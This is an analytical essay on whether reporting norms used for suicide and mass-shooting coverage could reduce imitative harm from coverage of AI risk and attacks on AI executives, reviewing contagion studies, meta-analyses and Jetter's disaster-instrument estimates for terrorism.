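# Could reporting norms that limit imitation reduce harm from coverage of AI risk and AI figures?

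## How news coverage could spread harm, and what counts as evidence

In April 2026, someone attacked the house of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder, and he pleaded not guilty, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). Editors covering such an attack have to decide whether to name the suspect, whether to quote or summarise any document police found, whether to show the house, and whether to describe the attack as a single incident or as part of a wave.

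Editors have faced the same problem with suicide and mass shootings, and both fields have reporting guidelines, which are usually voluntary recommendations on how to cover a subject. The guidelines reflect a worry about media contagion, which is a rise in an act caused by coverage of earlier acts of the same kind. Some of the recommendations are manner norms, which concern how reporters tell a story. For example, a newspaper can omit a home address and still report everything that matters about an attack. Others are subject norms, which concern the facts, claims or people that reporters may cover at all. The distinction matters more for AI than for suicide because the people these norms would protect run powerful companies that the press has good reason to criticise.

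### Contagion and its rivals

Researchers use the word "contagion" loosely. In *Suicide Contagion*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2014) reviewed 340 publications and found that a fifth used the word to mean only that similar acts had happened close together. Those publications were describing clustering, in which events happen closer together in time than chance predicts, whatever the cause. Cheng and colleagues argue that inferring contagion from a cluster is circular, because the closeness of the events is then both what needs explaining and the proof of the explanation.

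Even clustering is hard to establish, because random events bunch together. If attacks happened purely at random, twelve times a year on average, about one in five gaps between consecutive attacks would be shorter than a week. Londoners in the Second World War thought they saw a pattern in where German bombs fell, but a later analysis found the spread to be random, according to Macmillan Learning's *Could Mass Killings Be Contagious?* (2016). To account for chance, the criminologist Adam Lankford and his co-author Sara Tomek generated 116,000 random dates and compared the clusters among them with the real clusters of US mass killings. They found no sign of short-term contagion, according to a University of Alabama summary. In *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (2015), Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues fitted a different model and did find bunching, which lasted about 13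 days after each killing. But clustering beyond what chance would produce doesn't show that news coverage caused it. Towers's team suggested coverage as the link but did not test it, as The Trace (2023) points out.

Several acts can also share a cause outside the press. Ellis and colleagues trace a recent surge in threats against AI companies to growing public opposition to the technology. If that is right, two angry people might attack within a month of each other without either having read about the other, and the count of attacks would be the same as under contagion.

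Reverse causation could also explain a link between coverage and attacks, since more attacks produce more coverage even if coverage causes no attacks. Jetter (2017), in *The effect of media attention on terrorism*, adds the possibility that reporters expect further attacks and increase their coverage beforehand. Something similar can happen with a single person. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *When severe violence becomes a script*, argues that people already close to violence seek out stories about it, so an attacker may have collected news clippings because of an existing intention that the clippings did nothing to cause.

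Resemblance between two acts does not prove much. Mohiyeddini cites a 2002 Texas murder trial in which the prosecution's expert testified that a television drama had shown a similar killing, and an acquittal, shortly before the defendant killed her children. Prosecutors used the testimony to suggest that she had copied the programme, but no such episode existed. An appeal court reversed the conviction, and a second jury found her not guilty by reason of insanity. Mohiyeddini would accept that a story influenced someone only if dated records show that the person's plans changed after exposure to it, in details particular to that story, and the person's earlier state does not explain the change. Few cases will meet that standard, but it is useful for judging headlines about a "copycat".

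### Five ways a story could lead to another act

The oldest explanation is that people imitate someone they read about. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021) describes two versions of this idea. In social learning theory, a vulnerable reader learns from a report to see suicide as a way of dealing with personal trouble. In identification theory, the reader follows someone they feel attached to, either because that person is of the same age, sex or situation or because they are famous and admired. *The Contagion of Criminal Violence* (Berkowitz and Macaulay) describes an 18-year-old in Arizona who killed five people in 1966 and told police that he got the idea from news of two mass murders that summer, about three months earlier. The delay can be much longer. According to research cited in *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings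 In The United States* (Diouane and Silver, 2026), nearly 80% of mass shooters who took an earlier attacker as a role model struck more than a year after that attacker, and the average gap was about eight years. A study limited to the two weeks after a news story would miss most of these attacks.

Coverage can also teach a method to someone who doesn't admire the attacker. Mohiyeddini, drawing on the criminologist Ray Surette, argues that offenders take techniques from the media more often than motives. A minority of the prisoners Surette studied said they had attempted a crime they had seen depicted, and they usually copied the method. If so, leaving the method out of a story might not make the next attack less likely, but it might make it clumsier, which would still be useful. People can also learn methods outside the press. *Forensic psychiatry in the age of the internet* concerns an adolescent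 who used online forums to plan a mass shooting.

Meindl, Ivy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* that a person who craves attention can learn from coverage that a mass shooting brings almost certain, immediate fame that lasts for years and takes no talent. A study of 4,934 newspaper photographs published after three US shootings gives this some support. It found that, per person, papers pictured the attackers 16 times as often as the victims, according to Pacific Standard's *Does Naming the Shooter in the Media Lead to More Mass Violence?*. The argument about fame is the basis for the no-notoriety rule, under which outlets withhold or limit an attacker's name, picture and manifesto. Meindl and colleagues say that fame-seekers are a subset of mass shooters, so the rule could work only on some of them. Even with fame-seekers it could fail, because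 coverage might inspire attacks through something other than the name, and people might still learn the name through social media.

A fourth possibility is that repeated coverage makes an act seem normal, like something people now do. People can badly misjudge how often such acts happen. According to the University of Illinois' *Mass killings happen randomly, yet rate has remained steady, study finds*, mass killings in the United States continued at a steady rate for more than a decade, while news coverage of them may have grown. Anyone judging by headlines could have concluded that the killings were becoming more frequent.

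The last mechanism is the belief that an act is justified. Berkowitz and Macaulay cite experiments in which people who saw violence as wrong held back their own aggression, at least for a while. They therefore expected the murder of President Kennedy, which horrified the country, to suppress violent crime at first and to raise it only after the shock had worn off. By the same reasoning, a report that leads readers to think the victim deserved the violence would remove that restraint. An accurate account of a company's misconduct might do so for the rare reader who is looking for a reason to use violence.

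Each mechanism puts the blame on a different part of the story, and each should leave a different trace in the data.

| Mechanism | Details that would do the damage | Trace to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a model | Age, background, troubles and photographs of the person who acted | Later acts by people who resemble that person, sometimes years on |
| Instruction in a method | Technique, equipment, gaps in security, an address | The same method spreading, perhaps with no change in the total |
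| Promise of fame | Name, face, manifesto, prominence, rankings by death toll | Fewer attention-seeking attackers where outlets withhold the name |
| Impression that the act is normal | Words such as "wave" or "epidemic", running tallies, sheer volume | A rise that follows the amount of coverage, whatever it contains |
| Belief that the act is justified | A sympathetic telling of the motive, a target who seems to deserve it | More acts against the same kind of target, by various methods |

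A front-page profile of an attacker usually contains most of these details. If a study finds harm after such profiles, editors have reason to worry but can't tell from the study which details to cut.

### Four kinds of AI story

An attack on an AI figure or company is the closest match to the mass shootings and terrorism that researchers have studied, and all five mechanisms could apply. It matters what reporters count as an attack. In July 2026, protesters laid body bags outside OpenAI's headquarters over the company's work with the US Department of Defense. Dellinger (2026) wrote that the display was not a threat, but the headline, *Body Bags Found Outside OpenAI HQ as Execs Increasingly Fear for Their Lives*, paired it with executives' fear of being killed. If contagion through apparent normality is real, such headlines could add to it by making readers think attacks are more common than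 they are. They also make lawful protest look like a step toward violence.

AI catastrophe coverage, meaning journalism about the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or loss of human control, is much further from what the research covers. A warning about the future contains no attacker to resemble, no method to copy and no criminal to make famous. Violence that followed it would not be media contagion as defined here, since there is no earlier act of the same kind. The remaining risk is that the coverage seems to justify violence. A reader who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone might conclude that stopping them by force is self-defence. A writer can give an extremely severe warning and still direct readers' anger to the courts. Kayyem (2026), a former US homeland security official, named Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei in a note that said the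 destruction of humanity seemed imminent, then pointed to criminal law as a means of punishing those responsible.

The justification problem is most acute in critical investigations of a named person, because their purpose is to identify who did what. In such coverage, it is sometimes easy to separate how a story is written from what it reports. *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman* (Tangermann, 2026) described Altman as "public enemy number one". An editor could cut that phrase and keep every fact about the opposition to data centres, but a rule against stories that might make readers angry at Altman would remove those facts too.

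A news story about a suicide linked to a chatbot is both a suicide report and an inquiry into a company's product. Research on the Werther effect, a rise in suicides after media reports or portrayals of suicide, applies to such a story. Readers may imitate the death, and the story may teach them a method, including how the user got the chatbot to go along. A sympathetic account can also make suicide seem a reasonable response to distress, which is a different kind of justification from one that makes an attack seem acceptable. But the public has an interest in knowing what the chatbot wrote. Reporters can usually show that a safeguard failed without reproducing the method it failed to withhold.

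### Reading the numbers

Suppose a region would normally have 100 suicides in a month but has 113 after a celebrity's death. The rate ratio is the rate after exposure divided by the rate expected without it, so a ratio of 1 means no change. Here it is 1.13, a 13% increase. Mohiyeddini cites a pooled rise of about this size after reports of celebrity suicides.

Monthly death counts vary by chance, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions. If 113 people died in a month when 100 deaths were expected, the interval for the ratio of actual to expected deaths would run from about 0.93 to 1.36. That range includes 1, so chance could explain the difference in that month. In a large country with 11,300 deaths against an expected 10,000, the ratio would be the same but the interval would narrow to between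 1.11 and 1.15. Attacks on AI executives are so rare that any interval for them would be very wide.

Other studies estimate how many later events each event triggers, so a value of 0, rather than 1, means no effect. Diouane and Silver analysed 200 US mass shootings to see whether a perpetrator's survival or death affects how later attacks end. They estimated that each attack whose perpetrator survived triggered 0.34 later attacks in which the perpetrator died at the scene, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.81. Their model doesn't allow values below zero, so an interval just above zero is weaker evidence of an effect than it would be in a model that does.

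A time-series design compares counts after an event with the number expected from earlier counts. Berkowitz and Macaulay took monthly crime figures for 40 US cities from 1960 to 1966, adjusted for the long-term trend and the seasons, and looked at the months after the Kennedy assassination and after the two mass murders of 1966. Violent crime rose unusually in both periods. Non-violent crime did not appear to, which counts against a general rise in lawbreaking. But Berkowitz and Macaulay concede that police officers shaken by the news may have recorded more fights as serious assaults. The design also cannot separate an event's effect from the effects of anything else that happened in the same month.

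To separate the effect of coverage from common causes and reverse causation, economists look for an instrumental variable, an outside event that changes coverage but affects later attacks only through coverage. Jetter used natural disasters in the United States. A storm in Tennessee can push an attack in Iraq out of the *New York Times*, but it is unlikely to affect terrorists in Iraq in any other way. Jetter's data cover 61,132 days of attacks in 201 countries. With other influences held constant, a US disaster was associated with about 0.36 fewer articles mentioning the attacked country and almost 0.5 fewer attacks there over the following week. Dividing the drop in attacks by the drop in articles gives Jetter's estimate of roughly 1.4 further attacks per additional article.

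An ordinary regression on the same data, without the instrument, shows no reliable link between coverage and attacks. Taken at face value, it implies that it would take more than 20 articles to account for one attack, which is far from the instrumental estimate. Jetter notes that governments may tighten security when further attacks seem likely, which could hide a real effect from the ordinary regression. Alternatively, disasters may affect the attack figures in some way other than through news coverage. Terrorists might hold back when they know that nobody is watching, but attacks were no rarer on disaster days than on other days, whereas they fell from 7.9 to 6.4 a day during football World Cups, whose dates are known in advance. The people who compile the database might also miss attacks while reporters are busy elsewhere. Jetter found no shortage of sources on the day before a disaster,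 but testing this possibility requires looking at the days after it.

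## Suicide after news reports: population studies and experiments

Researchers have published more than 150 studies of suicide after media reports. Most are before-and-after comparisons or time series without an instrument like Jetter's.

The most complete summary of this work is *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (2020), a meta-analysis by Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues. It pools the results of earlier studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. The researchers searched for studies up to September 2019 and read 143 papers in full. They kept only studies of news and other non-fiction that counted deaths, not attempts or suicidal thoughts, and that compared suicides before and after the coverage, with a follow-up of two months or less. They excluded data from before the end of the Second World War, studies of a single group such as teenagers,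 and studies of methods that were only just emerging. When several papers covered the same celebrities in the same place, they used only one.

Thirty-one studies met these rules. The team rated each study's risk of bias, based mostly on how well the study accounted for other influences on the suicide rate, and none received the best rating. The team used the 20 studies at moderate risk in the main analyses and the other 11, at serious risk, only as a check.

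| Coverage | What researchers counted | Studies | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Median follow-up (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 28 days (7 to 60) |
| A celebrity's suicide, with the method reported | Suicides by the same method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) | 28 days (14 to 60) |
| One more article about suicide of any kind | All suicides | 5 | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) | 1 day (1 to 8) |

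Suppose a country expects 400 suicides in 28 days. After a celebrity's suicide, a ratio of 1.13 means about 452, or 52 more, with an interval from 32 to 72. If 100 of the 400 people would have used the same method as the celebrity, a ratio of 1.30 means 30 more deaths by that method, with an interval from 18 to 44. The 52 additional deaths already include these 30. The rise in the total also helps in interpreting the second row, because if readers who were going to die anyway had only switched methods, deaths by the celebrity's method would have risen but the total would have stayed the same.

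### How far to trust the 13%

Journals are less likely to publish a study that finds no effect, and researchers are less likely to submit one. A standard check is to plot each study's result against its precision. The less precise studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, and a gap on one side suggests that some results were not published. The plot for the 14 celebrity studies was lopsided, with few results between "no effect" and the average. In a statistical test, the probability of such a lopsided plot arising by chance was about 1%. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues accept that their estimate is too high if the missing studies exist.

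A later American study, *Suicide mortality in the United States following the suicides of Kate Spade* (Sinyor, Tran and colleagues, 2020), found 4.8% more suicides than expected in the period after two celebrities died in 2018, which is below the meta-analysis's interval of 8% to 18%. The pattern was otherwise similar, in that deaths by the method the celebrities had used rose by 14.5%, or 392 deaths, while deaths by all other methods together did not rise significantly.

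The results in the meta-analysis also differ by much more than chance would produce. I², the share of the variation between studies that chance doesn't explain, was 83.5%. A Japanese study of 109 celebrity deaths found a 5% rise. A South Korean study of 15 found a 134% rise, but its interval was so wide that it hardly affected the average. The 13% is therefore an average over very different events. Its interval of 8% to 18% shows how uncertain that average is, not the range an editor should expect after the next celebrity death.

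Some of the variation is related to who died. Suicides rose by an average of 17% in studies of entertainers and 8% in studies of other celebrities or mixed groups. But most studies of entertainers covered only one death, and single-death studies also averaged 17%, compared with 8% for studies of several deaths. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues think this is because researchers who studied a single death usually picked someone very famous. Some researchers may also have picked a death because suicides seemed to rise after it, which is much harder to do in a study that includes every celebrity death over 20 years. If this kind of selection explains the gap, 8% is the better estimate, and the country in the example would have 32 extra deaths instead of 52. Three of the 14 studies also concerned the same American actor, and dropping two of them lowers the pooled rise to 10%.

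Reverse causation is much less of a problem here than in research on terrorism, because an increase in suicides next month can't cause a celebrity's death today. A common cause, such as an economic shock, might affect a celebrity and many other people at once, but to explain the findings this would have to happen repeatedly, in different countries, at about the time a celebrity died. Five of the 14 studies adjusted for influences beyond the season and the long-term trend, and they found a slightly larger rise in suicides than the other nine (17% against 12%). That doesn't rule out confounding, but it gives no sign that better adjustment removes the effect.

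It is harder to separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the death itself. When a famous person dies by suicide, the news spreads widely, and some fans may be in danger however carefully reporters write. None of the studies in the meta-analysis rated the stories against reporting guidelines, so the 13% figure can't be used to estimate how many deaths better reporting would prevent. The 30% figure has the same limitation. It compares deaths by one method before and after the coverage, rather than coverage that described the method with coverage that left it out. It therefore doesn't prove that leaving out the method saves lives, although people could easily read it that way.

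In 2005 the sociologist Steven Stack combined findings from 55 studies and found an apparent Werther effect in only 36% of them. Sceptics sometimes cite this review, but it is weak evidence against a small effect, because individual studies often miss one. In a region that expects 100 suicides a month, for example, a true rise of 13% would reach statistical significance only about one time in four. If coverage had no effect, only 2 or 3 studies in 100 should find a significant increase by chance. Stack's 36% is far higher, though selective publication could have raised it.

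The same caution applies to counts of studies that support contagion. Of the 108 papers Domaradzki reviewed, 69 reported harm, 16 no effect, 4 a protective effect and 9 mixed or conflicting results. Domaradzki concludes that the relationship is causal, but a tally of published papers can't establish that, especially since most unpublished studies may have found no effect. Summaries of this literature also contain mistakes. According to Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, a 2012 meta-analysis of ten studies found 2.6 additional suicides per million people in the month after a celebrity's death. Domaradzki gives the figure as 2.6 per 100,000, ten times as many.

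Stack's reviews are more useful for showing which kinds of suicide stories are linked to copycat effects. Domaradzki reports that studies of entertainers or politicians were 14.3 times as likely as other studies to find a copycat effect, and that studies of real deaths were about four times as likely to find one as studies of fictional deaths. These multiples compare the chances of finding an effect, not the number of deaths. Domaradzki also notes that the suicides of famous villains and of the economic elite don't seem to lead to imitation. This fits the theory that readers imitate people they admire, and suggests that prominence alone isn't enough to prompt imitation.

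### Coverage of suicide in general

For general reporting, by contrast, each additional article about suicide was associated with 0.2% more suicides, and the confidence interval includes no change. This estimate comes from only five studies, four from Taiwan or Hong Kong and one of American television news. Three of them tracked the suicide rate for just one day.

Heavy coverage could still be harmful. The ratio of 1.002 is for one article, whereas the ratio of 1.13 is for a celebrity's death and all the articles that followed. If the effects of articles multiply, 20 more articles would give a ratio of 1.04, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.17, which includes 1.13. The five studies also used broad searches that could catch news of deaths, articles about prevention and stories of recovery, so harm from some articles could have cancelled out benefits from others.

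The good evidence that suicide coverage causes harm comes from reports about the deaths of particular people, especially famous ones. Nobody has shown that writing about suicide as a topic is dangerous. An article about the chance that AI causes human extinction is more like an article about suicide rates than a report of a celebrity's death, because it contains nobody to imitate. The suicide evidence therefore offers some support for norms about how to report individual cases, but very little for discouraging coverage of a whole topic, such as warnings about AI.

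### Does more coverage mean more deaths?

If coverage causes suicides, more coverage should cause more suicides. Several researchers have reported this pattern, called a dose-response relationship. For *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010) collected 497 articles about suicide that Austria's 11 largest national newspapers published in the first half of 2005. For each article, they compared the suicide rate in the week starting on the day of publication with the rate in a week shortly before. The rate changed by an average of 0.22 per 100,000 in regions where the newspaper reached more than 10% of people, and by 0.09 in the rest of the country.

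Chance could produce this difference. The comparison used the size of the change and ignored its direction, so a fall in suicides counted the same as a rise. Weekly rates also jump around more in small populations. The newspapers' main regions had between 362,000 and 3.5 million inhabitants, out of roughly 8 million in Austria, so the rest of the country was always the larger area. Its suicide rate would have been steadier even if nobody had read a newspaper. Another result from the same study is better evidence of a dose effect. Articles on events that newspapers covered repeatedly tended to precede small rises in suicide, with a correlation of 0.12. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.)

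Mestas and Arendt (2023) looked for the pattern over a much longer period in *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism*. They coded 14,638 articles about suicide from Austrian newspapers between 1819, when suicide statistics for the region begin, and 1899. They randomly sampled up to 30 articles per newspaper per year and recorded four things that current guidelines warn against: details of the method, details of the place, personal details that help readers identify with the person who died, and prominent display. Reporting with these features increased sharply over the century. The suicide rate also tended to rise in years with a lot of this reporting.

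Mestas and Arendt interpret this result cautiously, with good reason. Austria was industrialising, people were moving to cities, and religion was losing influence, all of which scholars have blamed for the rise in suicide. Some of the same changes also led to a cheap popular press. More suicides also give newspapers more suicides to report, and an earlier study by Arendt found that the number of articles rose and fell with the suicide rate, as would be expected if suicides drove coverage. Linking coverage to yearly increases in the rate, and not just to its level, makes a shared long-term trend a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out reverse causation within a year.

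Daily data from a single place make it easier to tell whether news coverage or suicidal behaviour came first. In *How does news coverage of suicide affect suicidal behaviour*, Marzano, Spence and colleagues (2025) studied a coastal location in the UK where suicides are unusually frequent. They compared records of 278 suspected suicides there between 2017 and 2023, as well as 3,050 interventions by a rescue charity, with 38,595 British news items about suicide, 403 of them about the location.

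More news about the location was correlated with more suspected suicides on the same day and one, two and six days later, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.14. Weekly correlations were higher, but even the highest, 0.27, would mean that coverage accounted for only about 7% of the variation from week to week. The same-day correlation is weak evidence of contagion, because about half of the stories came out at the time of an incident, so a death could easily have produced a story the same day. The correlations with later days are more informative. Marzano and colleagues also ran a Granger test and found that adding past coverage to a forecast based on past suicides improved the forecast, but this test can't rule out a third factor that drives both coverage and suicides.

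The link was clearest in 2018 and 2019, when newspapers covered a few incidents repeatedly, including one that produced 59 news items. From 2020 to 2023 coverage dropped, and the correlations on later days disappeared. The paper's summary describes the association in those years as no longer significant, but its detailed results still show one on the same day. The yearly totals fit poorly with a simple dose-response relationship. The location had 54 suspected suicides in 2018, when newspapers ran 151 stories about it, and 54 again in 2022, when they ran 23.

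Marzano and colleagues also expected headlines that named the method or the place to have a stronger link with suicides than other coverage of the location, but they didn't find one. About four in five stories about the location had such headlines, so there were few others for comparison. Coverage of the location also had no significant association with the number of rescues. Together, the data give some support to the idea that repeated coverage of one death is risky for a few days, and much less support for any particular rule about headlines.

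### Stories of people who came through a crisis

The 2010 Austrian study is best known for finding that suicides tended to fall after articles mainly about someone who had thought about suicide but had not attempted it. Of the study's 497 articles, 26 were of this kind, and the correlation was −0.15. The researchers named this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who plans to kill himself until three boys remind him of another way to solve his problem. The term now covers any fall in suicides or suicidal thinking after stories of people who came through a crisis.

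Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also used a statistical model to sort the articles into groups with similar features. About 9% fell into a group they called "mastery of crisis", the only group after which suicides fell on average. Suicides rose slightly after articles in another group, which quoted experts, corrected myths and gave contact details for support services. They also rose after articles about statistics and research, which fits poorly with the near-zero result for general reporting in the later meta-analysis. The researchers suggest that newspapers often put expert comment into sensational stories. Alternatively, reporters may call experts when suicides are already rising, in which case the articles would be a result of the increase.

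All of these correlations are small, and the study could not establish cause. Many of the articles must have come out in the same week and region, so they shared the same change in the suicide rate and are not about 490 separate tests. Several features that guidelines discourage, including the person's name, a photograph and a place on the front page, showed no link with suicides. This is weak evidence that they are safe, because the data cover only six months in one country.

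Researchers can test the Papageno effect more rigorously than the Werther effect, because they can ethically give people a hopeful story but cannot ethically give vulnerable people one that might harm them. In a randomised trial, chance decides who sees the hopeful story and who sees something unrelated, so the groups should differ only in what they saw. Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*, obtained the original data from eight such trials with 2,350 participants, six in Austria and two in Australia. The material ranged from 30-second videos to three hours of television. Control groups saw something similar in form, such as an article about residents annoyed by a building project.

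The main analysis used six trials and 569 people who were more vulnerable to suicide, in most cases because they had scored above their trial's median for suicidal thoughts at the start. Those who read or watched a personal story of recovery had fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards than the control group, by 0.22 standard deviations (interval 0.04 to 0.39). With an effect of this size, the average person who had seen a story of recovery would be at about the 41st percentile of the control group for severity of suicidal thoughts, instead of the 50th.

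Among all participants in the six trials, the difference fell to 0.06 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero. Vulnerable people made up half of this larger group, so the stories probably did little for the other half. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues had planned to report results for more and less vulnerable people side by side, and made the vulnerable group the main analysis only after registering that plan. They say they did so because suicide prevention most needs to reach these people, which is reasonable, but the choice also put the favourable result first. The stories had no clear effect on willingness to seek help.

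The effect of a story may depend on who tells it. Niederkrotenthaler and Till (2020), in *Effects of suicide awareness materials on individuals with recent suicidal ideation*, recruited adults who had recently considered or attempted suicide. According to a summary by the National Elf Service, 86 read an article featuring someone who had been suicidal, 90 read a similar article featuring a mental health expert, and 90 read an unrelated article. Suicidal thoughts fell significantly in the first group. Medical Xpress' *Individuals with recent suicide attempts benefit from stories of overcoming suicidal ideation* (2020) reports that they also fell by an average of 9.6% in the group that read about the expert, but not significantly. This doesn't prove that the two articles differ in effect, because that requires comparing them directly. Till, Arendt and colleagues (2018) set out to do so with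 545 adults in *Effect of Educative Suicide Prevention News Articles Featuring Experts*. When the 2022 analysis added stories told by professionals and peers, the benefit for vulnerable people shrank to 0.13 standard deviations and was no longer significant.

Two more trials appeared too late for the pooled analysis. In *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents* (2021), Braun, Till and colleagues showed 148 teenagers a video about a boy who got help for his suicidal thoughts, and showed 151 others an unrelated video. The first group had fewer suicidal thoughts right after watching, and for up to four weeks it was more willing to seek help.

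In the other trial, a hopeful story seems to have upset some of the people it was meant for. *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* (Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2021) describes how 92 patients, nearly all of them in hospital, read an interview with someone who had called a crisis line and recovered, while another 80 patients read about a campaign to rebuild a railway. Among patients with depression and other mood disorders, the interview slightly reduced suicidal thoughts a week later, by 0.15 standard deviations. Patients with other diagnoses had slightly more suicidal thoughts immediately after reading it, by 0.19 standard deviations. This increase is uncertain, because the paper's summary gives an interval for it that excludes zero, while the discussion calls it just short of significant. Patients who read the interview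 were also in a worse mood right afterwards, though not a week later.

Research since then has moved to other media. *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025) tested the effect of posts by an invented influencer, modelled on the real account of a man who survived a suicide attempt. According to MedUni Vienna's *Social media posts can reduce suicidal thoughts*, participants' suicidal thoughts fell and their willingness to seek help rose, especially among those who had more suicidal thoughts to begin with. For *A “Papageno” Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults* (2025), Harness, Gardner and colleagues filmed five young people talking about how they had overcome a crisis. Their pilot had no control group and tested only whether viewers found the films acceptable and appropriate.

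None of the pooled trials measured deaths, and a trial that did would have to be enormous. At a rate of 15 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a trial with a million participants would have about 12 suicides in four weeks. The trials measured suicidal thoughts, which are a risk factor for suicide, but most people who have them do not die by suicide. A small fall in the average score might therefore mean fewer deaths or no change. Researchers have to use population data for evidence on deaths, which involves the same difficulties as the Werther studies.

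The newest study of this kind concerns a rescue in Tennessee on 11 September 2024, when the singer Jon Bon Jovi helped persuade a woman not to end her life. The story received a lot of attention. Gratzer's *From the Editor* summarises the analysis, which Shin and colleagues published in June 2026. Tennessee had 106 suicides in September 2024, 22% below the expected 136. Shin and colleagues also analysed 19 other states, and men and women separately, making 60 comparisons in all. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only the 26% fall among men in Tennessee remained significant.

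If the story caused that fall, its effect was about twice the average rise after a celebrity's suicide, and it appeared only in men, although the person in crisis was a woman. Men may have identified with the rescuer, but that is an explanation after the fact. The timing is also a problem because the researchers had only monthly figures, so the September total includes the ten days before the rescue.

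## Terrorism and mass shootings after news reports: natural experiments and clustering studies

The economist Michael Jetter uses disasters as an instrument to try to avoid the main weakness of before-and-after comparisons like the one in Tennessee. Jetter has done this in three studies, two about terrorism and one, with Jay Walker, about mass shootings.

### From a disaster to an estimate

Each estimate divides the effect of disasters on later attacks by their effect on coverage:

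attacks per article = (change in later attacks when a disaster strikes) ÷ (change in articles when a disaster strikes)

In an example with invented numbers, a newspaper ordinarily runs six articles about a country that has just suffered an attack, and ten more attacks follow within a week. When a disaster strikes elsewhere, the newspaper runs four articles and nine attacks follow. Two fewer articles go with one fewer attack, or half an attack per article.

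The calculation works only if the missing articles are the sole reason for the missing attack. Suppose disasters also prevent 0.4 attacks in some other way. The missing articles then account for only 0.6 of an attack, so the true figure is 0.3 attacks per article, not 0.5. The error is larger when disasters have less effect on coverage. If the newspaper had dropped only 0.2 articles, the same 0.4 attacks would have inflated the estimate by 2 attacks per article.

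### The *New York Times* and attacks abroad

Jetter's 2017 study of terrorism around the world covered attacks outside the United States between 1970 and 2012. For each day on which a country suffered an attack, Jetter counted the *New York Times* articles that mentioned the country and subtracted the usual daily number. This count includes articles about topics such as trade or sport, but a search for the word "terrorism" would have missed many reports of attacks. The 321 disasters in the study all happened in the United States and lasted a single day. They coincided with 2.5% of the attack days.

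When an attack fell on a day without a disaster, the attacked country appeared in 1.03 more articles than usual, and 5.04 further attacks followed within a week, on average. On disaster days the figures were 0.37 and 3.84. Dividing the difference of 1.20 attacks by the difference of 0.66 articles gives 1.8 further attacks per additional article. The estimate fell to 1.4 when Jetter controlled for the country, the season, the long-term trend, recent attacks and the features of the first attack. A test designed for instruments that only weakly affect coverage gave a lower limit of about 0.6.

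An American disaster probably displaces foreign news from television and other newspapers as well as the *Times*, so the *Times* count is a proxy for much wider coverage. The estimate therefore doesn't show that cutting one article would prevent 1.4 attacks. Disasters also displace minor stories more easily than major ones, so the estimate reflects coverage that editors were fairly willing to drop and may not apply to the saturation coverage that follows the worst attacks.

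Jetter also tested whether fewer attacks were recorded after disasters even though just as many happened. If so, recorded attacks should have fallen everywhere, but they fell only in countries attacked on the day of a disaster. Countries attacked the day before or the day after had no fewer recorded attacks in the following days, and the worldwide count didn't drop either. This is good evidence against a recording problem, and it also counts against any other way American disasters might reduce terrorism in general. Jetter also found that coverage did not "predict" attacks in the previous three or seven days, which it could not have caused.

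The precision of the result is more doubtful, because Jetter's margins of error may be too narrow. The study has over 60,000 observations, but the comparison depends on 321 disasters, and all the countries attacked on the same day share the same disaster. The margins allow for similarities between observations from one country, but not between countries on the same day.

If terrorists who miss out on publicity wait for a better moment, less coverage only delays attacks. Jetter found no rebound in attacks between 14 and 30 days after the first attack, or when extending the search to 45 and 60 days. Attacks remained slightly below the expected number, though the difference was not statistically significant. The results therefore fit prevention better than delay, but they are too imprecise to rule out a partial rebound.

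### Al-Qaeda in the American news

Jetter's 2017 working paper, *Terrorism and the Media*, estimated that each minute of al-Qaeda coverage in a 30-minute news programme causes about one attack in the following week. The paper covers 1,849 attacks by al-Qaeda and associated groups from the day after the September 11 attacks to the end of 2015. It uses the number of people killed in disasters worldwide as an instrumental variable, because higher death tolls reduced al-Qaeda coverage on CNN, NBC, CBS and Fox News.

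In the published version, *The inadvertent consequences of al-Qaeda news coverage* (2019), Jetter added the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* and estimated that an average amount of coverage caused 0.2 to 0.3 attacks per day over the next one to four weeks. This estimate is better to cite than the per-minute figure, which comes from an earlier analysis and is a different kind of quantity.

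Even the published estimate is surprisingly large. Al-Qaeda groups carried out about 0.35 attacks a day in the working paper's data, so average American coverage would account for well over half of them, even though these groups were fighting in Iraq and Yemen and had many local reasons to attack. The estimate comes from days when disasters reduced coverage, and extending it to a world without coverage requires assuming that every minute of coverage has the same effect. The result is better evidence that coverage had some effect than of what share of al-Qaeda's violence it caused.

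The effect came mainly from attacks that are easy to plan and from attacks in Iraq. The first finding makes sense, because a group can't organise a complicated operation in response to this week's news. The concentration in Iraq is harder to explain, because the effect did not simply appear wherever al-Qaeda was most active. The working paper lists 896 attacks in Yemen and 629 in Iraq.

Other things could also have changed in Iraq when a disaster filled the news. Jetter cites research on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict suggesting that governments prefer to attack when the world's attention is elsewhere. If forces fighting al-Qaeda did the same, their raids might explain a fall in its attacks. But many disasters come without warning, which leaves little time to plan a raid around them.

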